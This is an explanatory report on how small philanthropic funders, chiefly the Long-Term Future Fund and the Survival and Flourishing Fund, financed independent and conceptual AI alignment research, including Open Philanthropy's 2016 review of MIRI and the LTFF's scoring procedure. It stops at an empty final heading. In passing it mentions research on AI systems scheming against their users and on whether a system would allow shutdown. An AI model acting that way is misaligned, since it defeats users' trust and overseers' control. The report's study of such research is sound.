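# How small-grant funders backed independent and conceptual AI alignment research

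## Who are the small-grant funders, and whom do they fund?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their makers or users intend. Many of the people who work on it hold posts at AI companies, universities or research institutes, but others have no post. Since 2017 a few small philanthropic funders have paid individuals and tiny groups to work on alignment, often on theoretical questions far from any company's product. The two most important are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made grants from 2017 until it announced its closure in August 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has organised grant recommendations since 2019, mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn.

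Much alignment research is experimental. For example, a team might test a method for making a language model honest, or for detecting when it is dishonest. Conceptual alignment research works by argument, definition and mathematics, with few or no experiments on current models. A conceptual researcher might ask what it means, formally, for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions a system with a goal would let people switch it off. Supporters argue that results from today's models may not carry over to far more capable ones, and that a property must be defined before anyone can test for it. Critics answer that if a theory has no contact with real systems, there is no good way to find out whether it is wrong. The dispute matters to funders because, after six months, a conceptual researcher may have produced only a few essays and changed their mind about the problem.

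An independent researcher does alignment research on a grant or stipend, without a post at a university, company or institute. The sums are modest. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives two examples from 2023: $25,000 for six months of Joseph Bloom's research on the inner workings of language models, and $7,200 for five weeks so that the philosopher Rob Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Those are annual rates of $50,000 and about $75,000, with no promise of a second grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* payout report lists a $50,000 grant to John Wentworth, a conceptual researcher.

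Funders who make grants like these expect most of them to achieve little. Under this approach, which they call hits-based giving, a few large successes are supposed to make up for the rest. When EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, introduced a successor fund in 2026, it told donors that most grants would return little or nothing. Even when a grant clearly succeeds, the funder's share of the credit depends on the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the researcher had another offer, or would have done the work unpaid, the funder deserves less credit than the result suggests.

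### The funders in order of appearance

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) came first. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a hub of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Anyone could donate, and the fund relied on small donors at first. At the end of 2021 it received two large grants and said it would probably depend on larger funders from then on. Its grants usually ran from about $5,000 to $200,000. Individuals and new projects could apply at any time, without an introduction. Fund managers, most of them part-time, evaluated the applications and voted on them. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, recalled in *Closing the LTFF* that few others were making grants in AI safety when the fund began.

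The Long-Term Future Fund's remit covered threats to humanity's long-term future besides AI, but in practice its focus narrowed. When a forum user asked in August 2025 about grants outside AI and biosecurity, Parikh answered that the fund rarely made them, and that even biosecurity grants had become relatively rare (*Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, 2025).

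The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) followed in 2019. Its money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. For each round, SFF recruits a panel of grant evaluators, called recommenders, who state how valuable each extra dollar to an applicant would be. A method called the S-process combines their answers into one list of grants. SFF publishes the list, and other organizations pay the grants. SFF accepts applications from registered charities in most countries and from companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Individuals cannot apply alone, so an independent researcher must first find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money and pass it on.

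A full SFF round takes six to eight months, a long time for someone living on a stipend. SFF therefore also has Speculation Grants, which a single SFF grantor can make quickly, before decisions are made in the main round.

The Future Fund, a much richer funder, launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It brought regranting into the field, in which a funder gives a chosen person a budget and lets them make grants from it on their own. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) described a first group of 21 regrantors, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. It argued for regranting on the grounds that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities. Accounts of the fund's total giving differ. EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts it at around $100 million,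 while The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, relying on Reuters, counts $132 million across 262 grants and investments by June 2022. The second figure implies a mean of about half a million dollars, so the Future Fund was hardly a small-grant funder, but its regrantors could reach the same kind of people as the LTFF did. The fund shut in November 2022, when FTX collapsed.

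Two more programmes opened in 2023. One, Lightspeed Grants, was a project of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where much conceptual alignment research first appears. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone promised that applying would take one to two hours and that about five evaluators would read each application. Tallinn was again the main funder.

Manifund, the charitable arm of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, took up the regranting idea on a smaller budget. It began with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and 14 regrantors, who each had between $50,000 and $400,000. It looked for people and organisations that wanted between $1,000 and $200,000, and companies could sometimes qualify. It published every grant with the regrantor's reasons. The programme has stayed about the same size, with 13 regrantors giving away $2 million in 2025.

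The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, started in December 2023. It shares managers with the LTFF and focuses on AI. ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs, also occasionally funds alignment work, but *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 winners from 654 applicants in fields as different as maize genetics and kidney donation. Most winners received between $5,000 and $100,000.

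### Totals and typical grants

EA Funds reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total. The mean grant was about $42,000, or most of a year's living costs for one person.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, makes much larger grants than the LTFF. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it published 226 grants related to AI, totaling about $400 million. The mean was about $1.8 million, roughly forty times the LTFF's, though a few very large grants raise that mean and the typical grant is smaller. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to the safety research group Redwood Research, which is more than the LTFF gave out in nine years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, according to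 Manifund.

Governments have also overtaken the LTFF. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has raised £27 million from its partners, about as much as the LTFF has spent in its entire history. It chose 60 grantees in its first round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) falls between these extremes. The yearly figures below are totals of the rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except for the last row, which comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

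| Year | SFF total | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One round, in the last quarter |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | A main round, and $4.1 million for safety features built into AI chips |
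| 2025 | $34.33 million | One round |

The rows add up to about $145 million. This total already includes Lightspeed's grants, because Tallinn asked SFF to include them in its own announcement. Some of the money in the later rows may not be paid out. The 2025 total includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, part of it through new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

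SFF is small only in comparison with Coefficient Giving. In 2025 alone, it recommended about as much money as the LTFF paid out between 2017 and 2026. Its grants are also larger than the LTFF's. In 2025, the mean was a little under $390,000 and the median was about $240,000, enough to fund a small team for a year.

Most of those grants went to organisations. Only three entries on the 2025 list name individuals, all of them researchers with host charities: John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000), both through Lightcone Infrastructure, and James Payor ($202,000), through the Good Forever Foundation. Together they account for 2% of the round. Speculation Grants can get money to such researchers before the round ends. Wentworth had already received $200,000 this way before the recommenders finished, and Payor's Speculation Grant of $210,000 was slightly larger than the $202,000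 they eventually settled on.

### How much of it paid for theory

The small funders spent most of their money on things other than conceptual research. Supporting that research was not their purpose, though a reader might conclude otherwise from names like these.

About 86% of SFF's 2025 total went to a wide range of work on AI. The largest grant, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development. The AI Policy Institute received $1.6 million. SecureDNA, which falls outside the AI share, received $1.5 million to screen orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pathogen. Smaller grants went to journalists, lawyers, whistleblower support and think tanks.

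The recipients whose work is plainly conceptual are Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, the Eisenstat Research Program, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the Agent Foundations Field Network. Together they received about $1.7 million, or 5% of the round. The share rises to about 12% if we include groups that mix theory with experiments or train researchers of both kinds, such as Timaeus, the Topos Institute, ACS Research, Live Theory and PIBBSS (a programme that brings scholars from other sciences into alignment). Counting all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million as theory would raise it to 16%. That would be too high, because the institute pioneered conceptual alignment research but now puts much of its effort into warning the public and governments about AI. Another reader might classify a group or two differently, but no reasonable classification would make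 theory the main focus of the round.

The other funders spread their money similarly. Former LTFF manager Oliver Habryka described both the LTFF and the ARM Fund as focused almost entirely on AI but open to funding community building and even voting reform in the United States, in *Lightcone Commons*, his 2026 announcement of a new funding platform. Manifund's list of its best grants since 2023 included a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, a newsletter and podcast about China, and Apollo Research, which runs experiments to test whether models scheme against their users. The entry closest to theory was Timaeus, which started with $143,000 from four regrantors and applies a branch of mathematics to how neural networks learn.

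## Did larger funders really pass this work over?

A common argument for small-grant funders, that they pay for alignment research larger funders pass over, is about half right. For most of the period since 2017, the larger funder in question was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It had serious doubts about conceptual research and published them at length. But it also gave more to the best-known theory institute than the LTFF and SFF did together, paid some individuals directly, and for a time supplied a substantial part of the LTFF's budget.

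A large funder might decline such work because the grant is too small to justify a grantmaker's time, because the applicant has no institution, or because the funder doubts the research. If the grant is too small, the funder can give a lump sum to someone who makes small grants. An applicant without an institution can look for a fiscal sponsor. Neither step helps a researcher whose ideas the funder finds unpromising, who needs a funder with different opinions.

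Funders publish the grants they make but rarely the applications they reject, so there is little record of refusals. One exception is from 2016, when Open Philanthropy explained why it was giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a third of the yearly amount it had considered.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research, with a highly theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations. Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty, or what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that it lacks the computing power to settle. For example, a person who has not computed the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is a seven, even though the digit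 is not random. MIRI hoped that a full theory of reasoning would let people design powerful AI systems whose behaviour they could be confident about.

Open Philanthropy found the work hard to judge, so it organised a review. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy said that two of its four technical advisors read each of the four results that existed in writing. The advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. The fifth, on "logical induction", was not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

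The reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from one paper on how a proof system can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against granting MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

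Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to make one, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment and compensate its staff for their time on the review. Open Philanthropy counted neglect by other funders as a reason to support MIRI's research, which was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other work it could fund.

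The review was also weaker evidence than one would expect from the effort behind it. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not the research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, we can learn little about the research from the reviewers' reaction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as long conversations with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

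Fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant. The main reason, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The small funders used the same reasoning, known as hits-based giving.

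| Date | General support for MIRI | Period | Main influence on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about the theory, set against MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive outside review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's judgment |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same committee's pooled judgments |

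The committee behind the last two grants was Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it as the investigator for the 2019 grant. In 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, but that the committee's pooled judgments had determined the final amount. So the money grew even though the technical doubts remained. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. That was almost nine times the annual rate of the first grant. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gave $1.46 million of the 2020 money in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

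Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more than the small funders did. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, including any matching funds that its gifts attracted, compared with $3.4 million from SFF, $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn personally and $0.8 million from the LTFF. The biggest funder in the field was therefore also the biggest contributor to the founding institute of conceptual alignment research, which is evidence against the claim that large funders ignored this work.

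### Why the support stopped

The 2020 grant was the last large one in the series. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained publicly why. The doubts of 2016 may not have been the reason, since MIRI was losing confidence in its own programme at the time. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 because, according to MIRI (2024), alignment research at MIRI and in the wider field had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. A lack of money did not force the change. MIRI said it had not needed to raise more because of major support in 2020 and 2021 and its smaller research plans, and it expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024.

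Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager, has a different explanation for Open Philanthropy's later choices. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argues that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka says projects then had to pose no obvious risk to it, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, to argue for exceptions. The host warns that the episode is one-sided. If Habryka is right, an applicant could miss out on funding for a reason unrelated to size, institutions or the quality of research. But the change he describes came too late to explain why MIRI received no further large grant in 2021 or 2022.

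MIRI has since turned mainly to warning the public, and MIRI (2025) reported that it still did only a small amount of technical alignment research in house. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026). He also contributed to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform. A donor who avoided every risk to his reputation would be unlikely to choose these two recipients, though Moskovitz may have changed his mind since 2024. His gift to MIRI isn't evidence of a new interest in theory, because theory was no longer MIRI's main work.

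The 2016 decision reflected Open Philanthropy's general preference for experimental work. It expected safety research to be most effective when researchers worked closely with current machine learning, and it worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience with it. A decade later, AI companies are building their strongest systems with deep learning, the case in which the advisors expected MIRI's agenda to help least. Yet OpenAI, which does a great deal of experimental research, also sees a use for theory. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that if current methods do not scale as expected, the field will need outside work that is "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated". OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the UK AISI-led fund whose topics include computational complexity and game theory.

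### Small grants and people without an institution

Evaluating a small grant can take nearly as long as evaluating a large one. Coefficient published 226 AI grants for 2025. Giving away the same amount of money at the LTFF's average grant size would have taken about 9,500 grants.

In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time", and that applicants should expect many refusals, even of good proposals, because Coefficient wanted to prioritise its most important bets. Most of the grants above $20 million that it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for new projects, asked for founders with ambitious initiatives. Someone seeking $40,000 to think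 about decision theory for six months is a poor match for these priorities.

Still, Coefficient has not said that it turns grants down for being small, and Open Philanthropy made some that were smaller than the LTFF's average. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Algorithmic Alignment Group* records $30,000 over three years for a research group under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Open Philanthropy also gave Professor Samet Oymak $100,000 for partly theoretical research on AI control and oversight. Both recipients were easier and quicker to assess than a stranger would be, because the group already had Open Philanthropy's support and Oymak had an academic post.

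The evidence that Open Philanthropy avoided funding individuals is weaker. It gave one individual, Rose Hadshar, $163,830 over two years for projects related to longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves far more attention than it gets. It also gave a three-month grant to someone who was learning to work on alignment infrastructure. We know of that grant only because the Long-Term Future Fund later topped it up, giving $44,552 at the end of 2021 to support that person and at least one colleague.

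More often, Open Philanthropy reached individuals through an organisation. In June 2018 it gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A year later it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. That programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains new alignment researchers, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes it as a speculative bet that succeeded. Neither the students nor the programmers had much institutional backing at the time. But none of these grants paid an independent researcher directly for conceptual alignment work.

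The clearest written example of a funder hesitating over a person without an institution comes from the LTFF itself. In late 2021 it wanted to give John Wentworth $50,000 for six months of general research. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who evaluated the application, had consistently been impressed with Wentworth's work and did not object to the amount. But the plan was so open-ended that some of the research might fall "outside of the scope of what we are able to fund" as a charity, so the LTFF passed the grant to a private donor. It did the same with $60,000 for Peter Hartree, because the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove. Someone working alone may have to make the case from scratch that their research serves the public, which a university can usually show. The LTFF expected to make grants like Wentworth's itself in future, so even this obstacle seemed temporary.

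### Money for other theorists, and for the LTFF

Open Philanthropy also funded theory groups other than MIRI. In November 2022 it gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years, following an earlier grant that March, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which reproduces the November grant's description. Christiano, the most sympathetic of the 2016 advisors, had founded the centre to look for alignment methods that would keep working as models grew more capable, and much of its research was mathematical. But the grant was for general support, and the centre also had a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, so not all of the money paid for theory. A $1.65 million grant to the University of Texas at Austin in May 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026), was for research on AI safety and computational complexity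 theory. That research is conceptual by almost any definition, but the recipient was a large university.

Open Philanthropy also funded small grants that it did not choose. In February 2022 it recommended $7,783,000 over two years for the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects, the EA Infrastructure Fund, to distribute as smaller grants (the date is from Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds*). It added $3,150,000, probably in May 2023, and $5,026,513 in December 2023. The two later sums also covered operating costs.

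These grants total about $16 million. Open Philanthropy did not publish the LTFF's share, but even a third would be over $5 million, and the LTFF gave out less than $35 million in its entire history. In a 2023 update, EA Funds said that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had contributed a substantial proportion of both funds' budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. When the LTFF ran short of money in 2023, Open Philanthropy offered up to $3.5 million to match donations to it. EA Funds reported on 21 December that donors had given enough to claim the full amount. The matching money may be part of the December grant, so adding the two together could count the same money twice.

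The two funders also shared people. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the end of 2021, worked for Open Philanthropy. In that year's final payout report, Bergal warned applicants not to treat an LTFF decision as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would decide. So the LTFF could still back a researcher whom Open Philanthropy would have rejected, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. In such a case, the LTFF contributed a different judgment and the time needed to reach it.

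### A $160 million grant for theory

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit with theory at the centre of its plans. Resolution, formerly Sequent, is led by Geoffrey Irving and had launched only the month before, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

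Resolution's case for theory differs from the one MIRI made in 2016. Resolution argues that the strongest AI systems can now make nontrivial progress on theoretical questions, so a well-funded team can use them to speed up the work. It also argues that theorists have more ways to check whether a result is correct than experimenters trying to improve a score. For example, a proof can be checked for validity, while a model can score well on a safety test and still be unsafe. But a valid proof about the wrong definition doesn't help either, which is the old objection to this kind of research. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments, and says it will count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

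Independent researchers could benefit from the grant in two ways. Resolution is hiring theorists and pays well above the norms of nonprofits and universities. It also has a small regranting budget within the $108 million, which it intends to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure that the whole community uses. Resolution has not published the size of that budget. If it were 1% of the base, an illustrative figure, it would pay for about 25 grants at the LTFF's average.

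Coefficient has also backed theorists in other ways. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But that money also goes to an organisation with a well-known founder. Theorists who share Resolution's approach may now find a salary more easily than a grant, but those who think the approach is mistaken gain much less, because Resolution's own staff will choose where the regranting money goes.

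Doubt about the research is therefore the best-documented reason for passing work over, but in MIRI's case it only made Open Philanthropy's initial funding smaller than it might have been. Small grants were a problem mainly because they took staff time, so Open Philanthropy paid the LTFF to make them on its behalf. There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy rejected people merely because they had no institution. The claim that larger funders passed this work over is strongest for people who worked alone, studied an unfashionable conceptual question, and needed only a small grant, such as a year's rent.

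## How did the Long-Term Future Fund decide on a grant?

When the LTFF backed a researcher whom Open Philanthropy would have refused, it relied on the judgment of a few people, most of whom had other jobs. One of them investigated the application and wrote up a case. The others could score it, and the fund approved the grant if the average score was high enough. As the number of applications grew, usually only the investigator and one other person assessed each one.

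### From application to payment

The fund tried to make applying quick. In a public question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) first suggested that applicants who had already thought their project through spend 30 to 60 minutes on the form, then revised this to one to four hours. Spending longer polishing the application was unlikely to help. Applicants could also tick a box that let the fund forward their proposal to other funders.

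Managers first removed applications that plainly did not fit the fund, a step known as desk rejection. One manager gave the example of a local charity that helps people recycle more. Such applicants seemed to be sending the same proposal to many funders.

The chair assigned each remaining application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who read the applicant's earlier work, contacted references and often talked to the applicant. Some managers investigated further. The fund's *May 2021* payout report includes Adam Gleave's case for giving up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge. Gleave looked through a list of prospective students and confirmed with a current student that the department was short of computing power. For a $17,000 biosecurity grant, fund manager Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's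 reasoning with a researcher outside academia.

The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and other managers could add their own scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the average score had to exceed 2.9 in August 2023, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years. The ARM Fund describes almost the same procedure in *Our grantmaking process*, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3.

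Managers used these scores mainly to judge how likely a grant was to deserve funding, not to measure good done per dollar. A score of 4 therefore did not mean a grant was twice as good as one with a score of 2. Managers also scored carelessly when the answer was obvious, so differences between scores far above the threshold mean little.

Averaging the scores gave an enthusiastic manager more influence than a majority vote would have. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and three managers give scores of 5, 1.5 and 1.5. The average is 2.67, so the fund makes the grant even though two of the three managers scored it below the threshold. If one of those two thinks the project would do harm and gives it −2 instead, the average drops to 1.5 and the fund rejects it. At the higher threshold of August 2023, the fund would have rejected the project in both cases.

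Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a disagreement among the fund's managers over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites that help newcomers enter AI safety. The investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the fund's bar, and some worried that the group was spreading itself too thin across about 15 projects. The managers voted, and the grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that a rare large success is more likely to excite one person than to please everyone mildly.

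When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced its April 2019 grants, they were still recommendations, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had to run its due-diligence tests before the money was released. Every grantee later had to report how they had spent it. Many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, so the fund normally did one only if the grantee applied for more money.

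Finally, the investigator explained the grant to donors in a public report. Grantees saw the text before the fund published it, and from mid-2021 they could also decline to appear in the report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*).

### From rounds to rolling applications

Until 2021 the fund took applications in rounds, so managers could plan around a few busy weeks. Asya Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, recalled three rounds a year when she joined in 2020, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 to give away. In April 2019 the managers reached a consensus through a mixture of independent votes and discussion.

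Bergal became chair in February 2021 and pushed for rolling applications, an idea she credits to Ozzie Gooen, a temporary manager that year. People could now apply whenever they needed money, for almost any project that might improve the long-term future. Bergal believes this greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in good proposals that other funders never had the chance to consider.

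It also brought in far more work. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Each applicant now had a separate deadline, and managers generally worked only three to ten hours a week. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. By 2023 most applications went to a single manager, with Bergal as a second reader. She said the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Averaging scores protects against one person's mistakes only if several people give scores, so it offered the least protection when the fund was making the most grants.

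Most of the managers had other jobs in the field they were funding. Evan Hubinger did research at MIRI, Oliver Habryka worked on LessWrong, and Bergal was at Open Philanthropy. Lawrence Chan worked at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. People like these could judge a technical proposal quickly and knew whom to ask about an applicant. They were also hard to recruit, especially in technical alignment, because they usually wanted to concentrate on their own work. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, and admitted this made her less persuasive as a recruiter.

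From early 2021 the fund therefore also used guest managers, who worked for a limited time under close supervision. The first were Daniel Eth, Hubinger and Gooen. Hubinger later became a permanent manager and then left, as did several others. A former manager, replying to Bergal's account, thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. In this manager's experience, existing managers had little time, training or support, "but a fair amount of power".

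### Acceptance rates and response times

An applicant's chances depended heavily on when they applied. The figures below come from the fund's payout reports and its managers' public statements.

| Period | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, out of all applications | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 15–30% | 16% | Not published |
| Late 2021 | 54% | Not published | Not published |
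| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | Median of 29 days |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% | Not published |

The two columns of acceptance rates imply that managers desk-rejected about 25% of applications in the third period and about 19% in the fourth. The acceptance rate among the remaining applications dropped by more than half, so the overall fall in 2023 did not come from an increase in hopeless proposals.

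The threshold rose mainly because money was short. It went from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and the whole field lost funding. It rose again in 2023 as the LTFF itself ran short, and Zhang and colleagues put the peak at around September. By the time they wrote, new donations had let the fund lower the threshold to roughly its early 2023 level.

The Long-Term Future Fund illustrated these thresholds for donors with invented grants that resembled real applications. One was $85,000 for a computer scientist with a PhD to spend a year moving into agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI had worked on. This person had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety but had produced no substantial results from it. The grant would have passed at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.5. By contrast, the fund would have paid $55,000 to a highly recommended theoretical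 computer scientist to study how current models fail, even if it had only $100,000 to give away in six months. The examples suggest that a theorist with a weak record was among the first to lose out when money was tight. They don't prove that managers held theory to a higher standard, because the proposals differed in both subject and strength of applicant.

The median response time of 29 days was fast compared with SFF's rounds of six to eight months. But a small number of applicants waited a very long time, and the mean over the fund's history up to 2023 was 54 days. Bergal acknowledged that the fund could not reliably answer urgent applications in time. In 2023 the fund also put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold, starting with the weakest, because it did not know how much money it would have. Some applicants learned of this only from a public forum, including one who had written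 twice in four months without an answer.

### Judging theory without experiments

Conceptual research left an investigator with little to check. Managers also rarely tried to calculate what a grant was worth. In 2023 one of them guessed that 5 to 20% of grants involved explicit cost-benefit estimates. Another said they more often compared an application with a borderline grant, meaning one that only just deserved funding. For example, if a borderline grant costs $40,000 and a new proposal costs $80,000, the manager asks whether the new project would do more good than two borderline ones. This avoids putting a number on the value of research, but the manager still has to judge the researcher.

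The same was true when managers did calculate costs and benefits. In 2021 Gleave estimated the value of topping up PhD students' stipends. An extra $20,000 a year might buy two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of about $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would have been very happy to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time, slightly in favour of paying $100, and inclined to refuse at $200. But these limits could be four times higher or lower depending on the student, so a student's ability could make as much difference as the whole range of costs.

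Managers looked for signs that someone was good at this kind of research. Earlier writing was one of the most useful, because a manager could often read years of an applicant's arguments on LessWrong or its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Some organisations kept their research private. In *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?* (2018), a manager explained that the fund relied in those cases on the quality of the organisation's past work and team, and might also consider the general direction of its research. The manager thought the field badly needed people to clear up its confusions, and trusted MIRI to do so even if it could not publish the results.

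References mattered more when the work was too difficult for the manager to assess. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on learning systems, though he had not engaged much with its central ideas or found anyone who could explain them simply. He had good references for Kosoy and had been impressed by her contributions to online discussions of other topics. This was reasonable evidence of her ability, but little evidence of whether the theory is useful.

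An interview could make up for a lack of written results, at least for a while. In July 2021 the fund gave Joe Collman $35,000, his third grant since 2019. Collman was studying ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, including debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who won. Gleave credited Collman with finding a new problem in debate and thought his idea for improving debate was promising, but could not fully assess the idea without a detailed write-up. An interview persuaded Gleave that the work had significant potential. Gleave would normally have wanted a record of successful projects after several years of funding, and planned to give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

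Newcomers from other fields had no record in alignment. Bergal said she looked at whether their work was impressive by the standards of their field, what their references said, and whether their proposal showed an understanding of the topic. She also relied on her impression after talking to them. Her bar for these grants was lower than for research projects, because a few months' stipend could lead to a career in alignment if a clever physicist turned out to be good at it.

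The managers also disagreed about how readily to fund independent researchers. Gleave thought that people rarely do great work alone and wanted a compelling reason why an applicant could not join an organisation. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in universities and were happier to fund independent work. One manager was willing to fund any safety research that enough smart researchers considered promising, but would have been unlikely to support speculative work on other routes to advanced AI if it were certain that such AI would arrive soon and look like a large neural network. An independent theorist's chances therefore depended partly on which manager received the application.

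### Adam Shimi's $60,000

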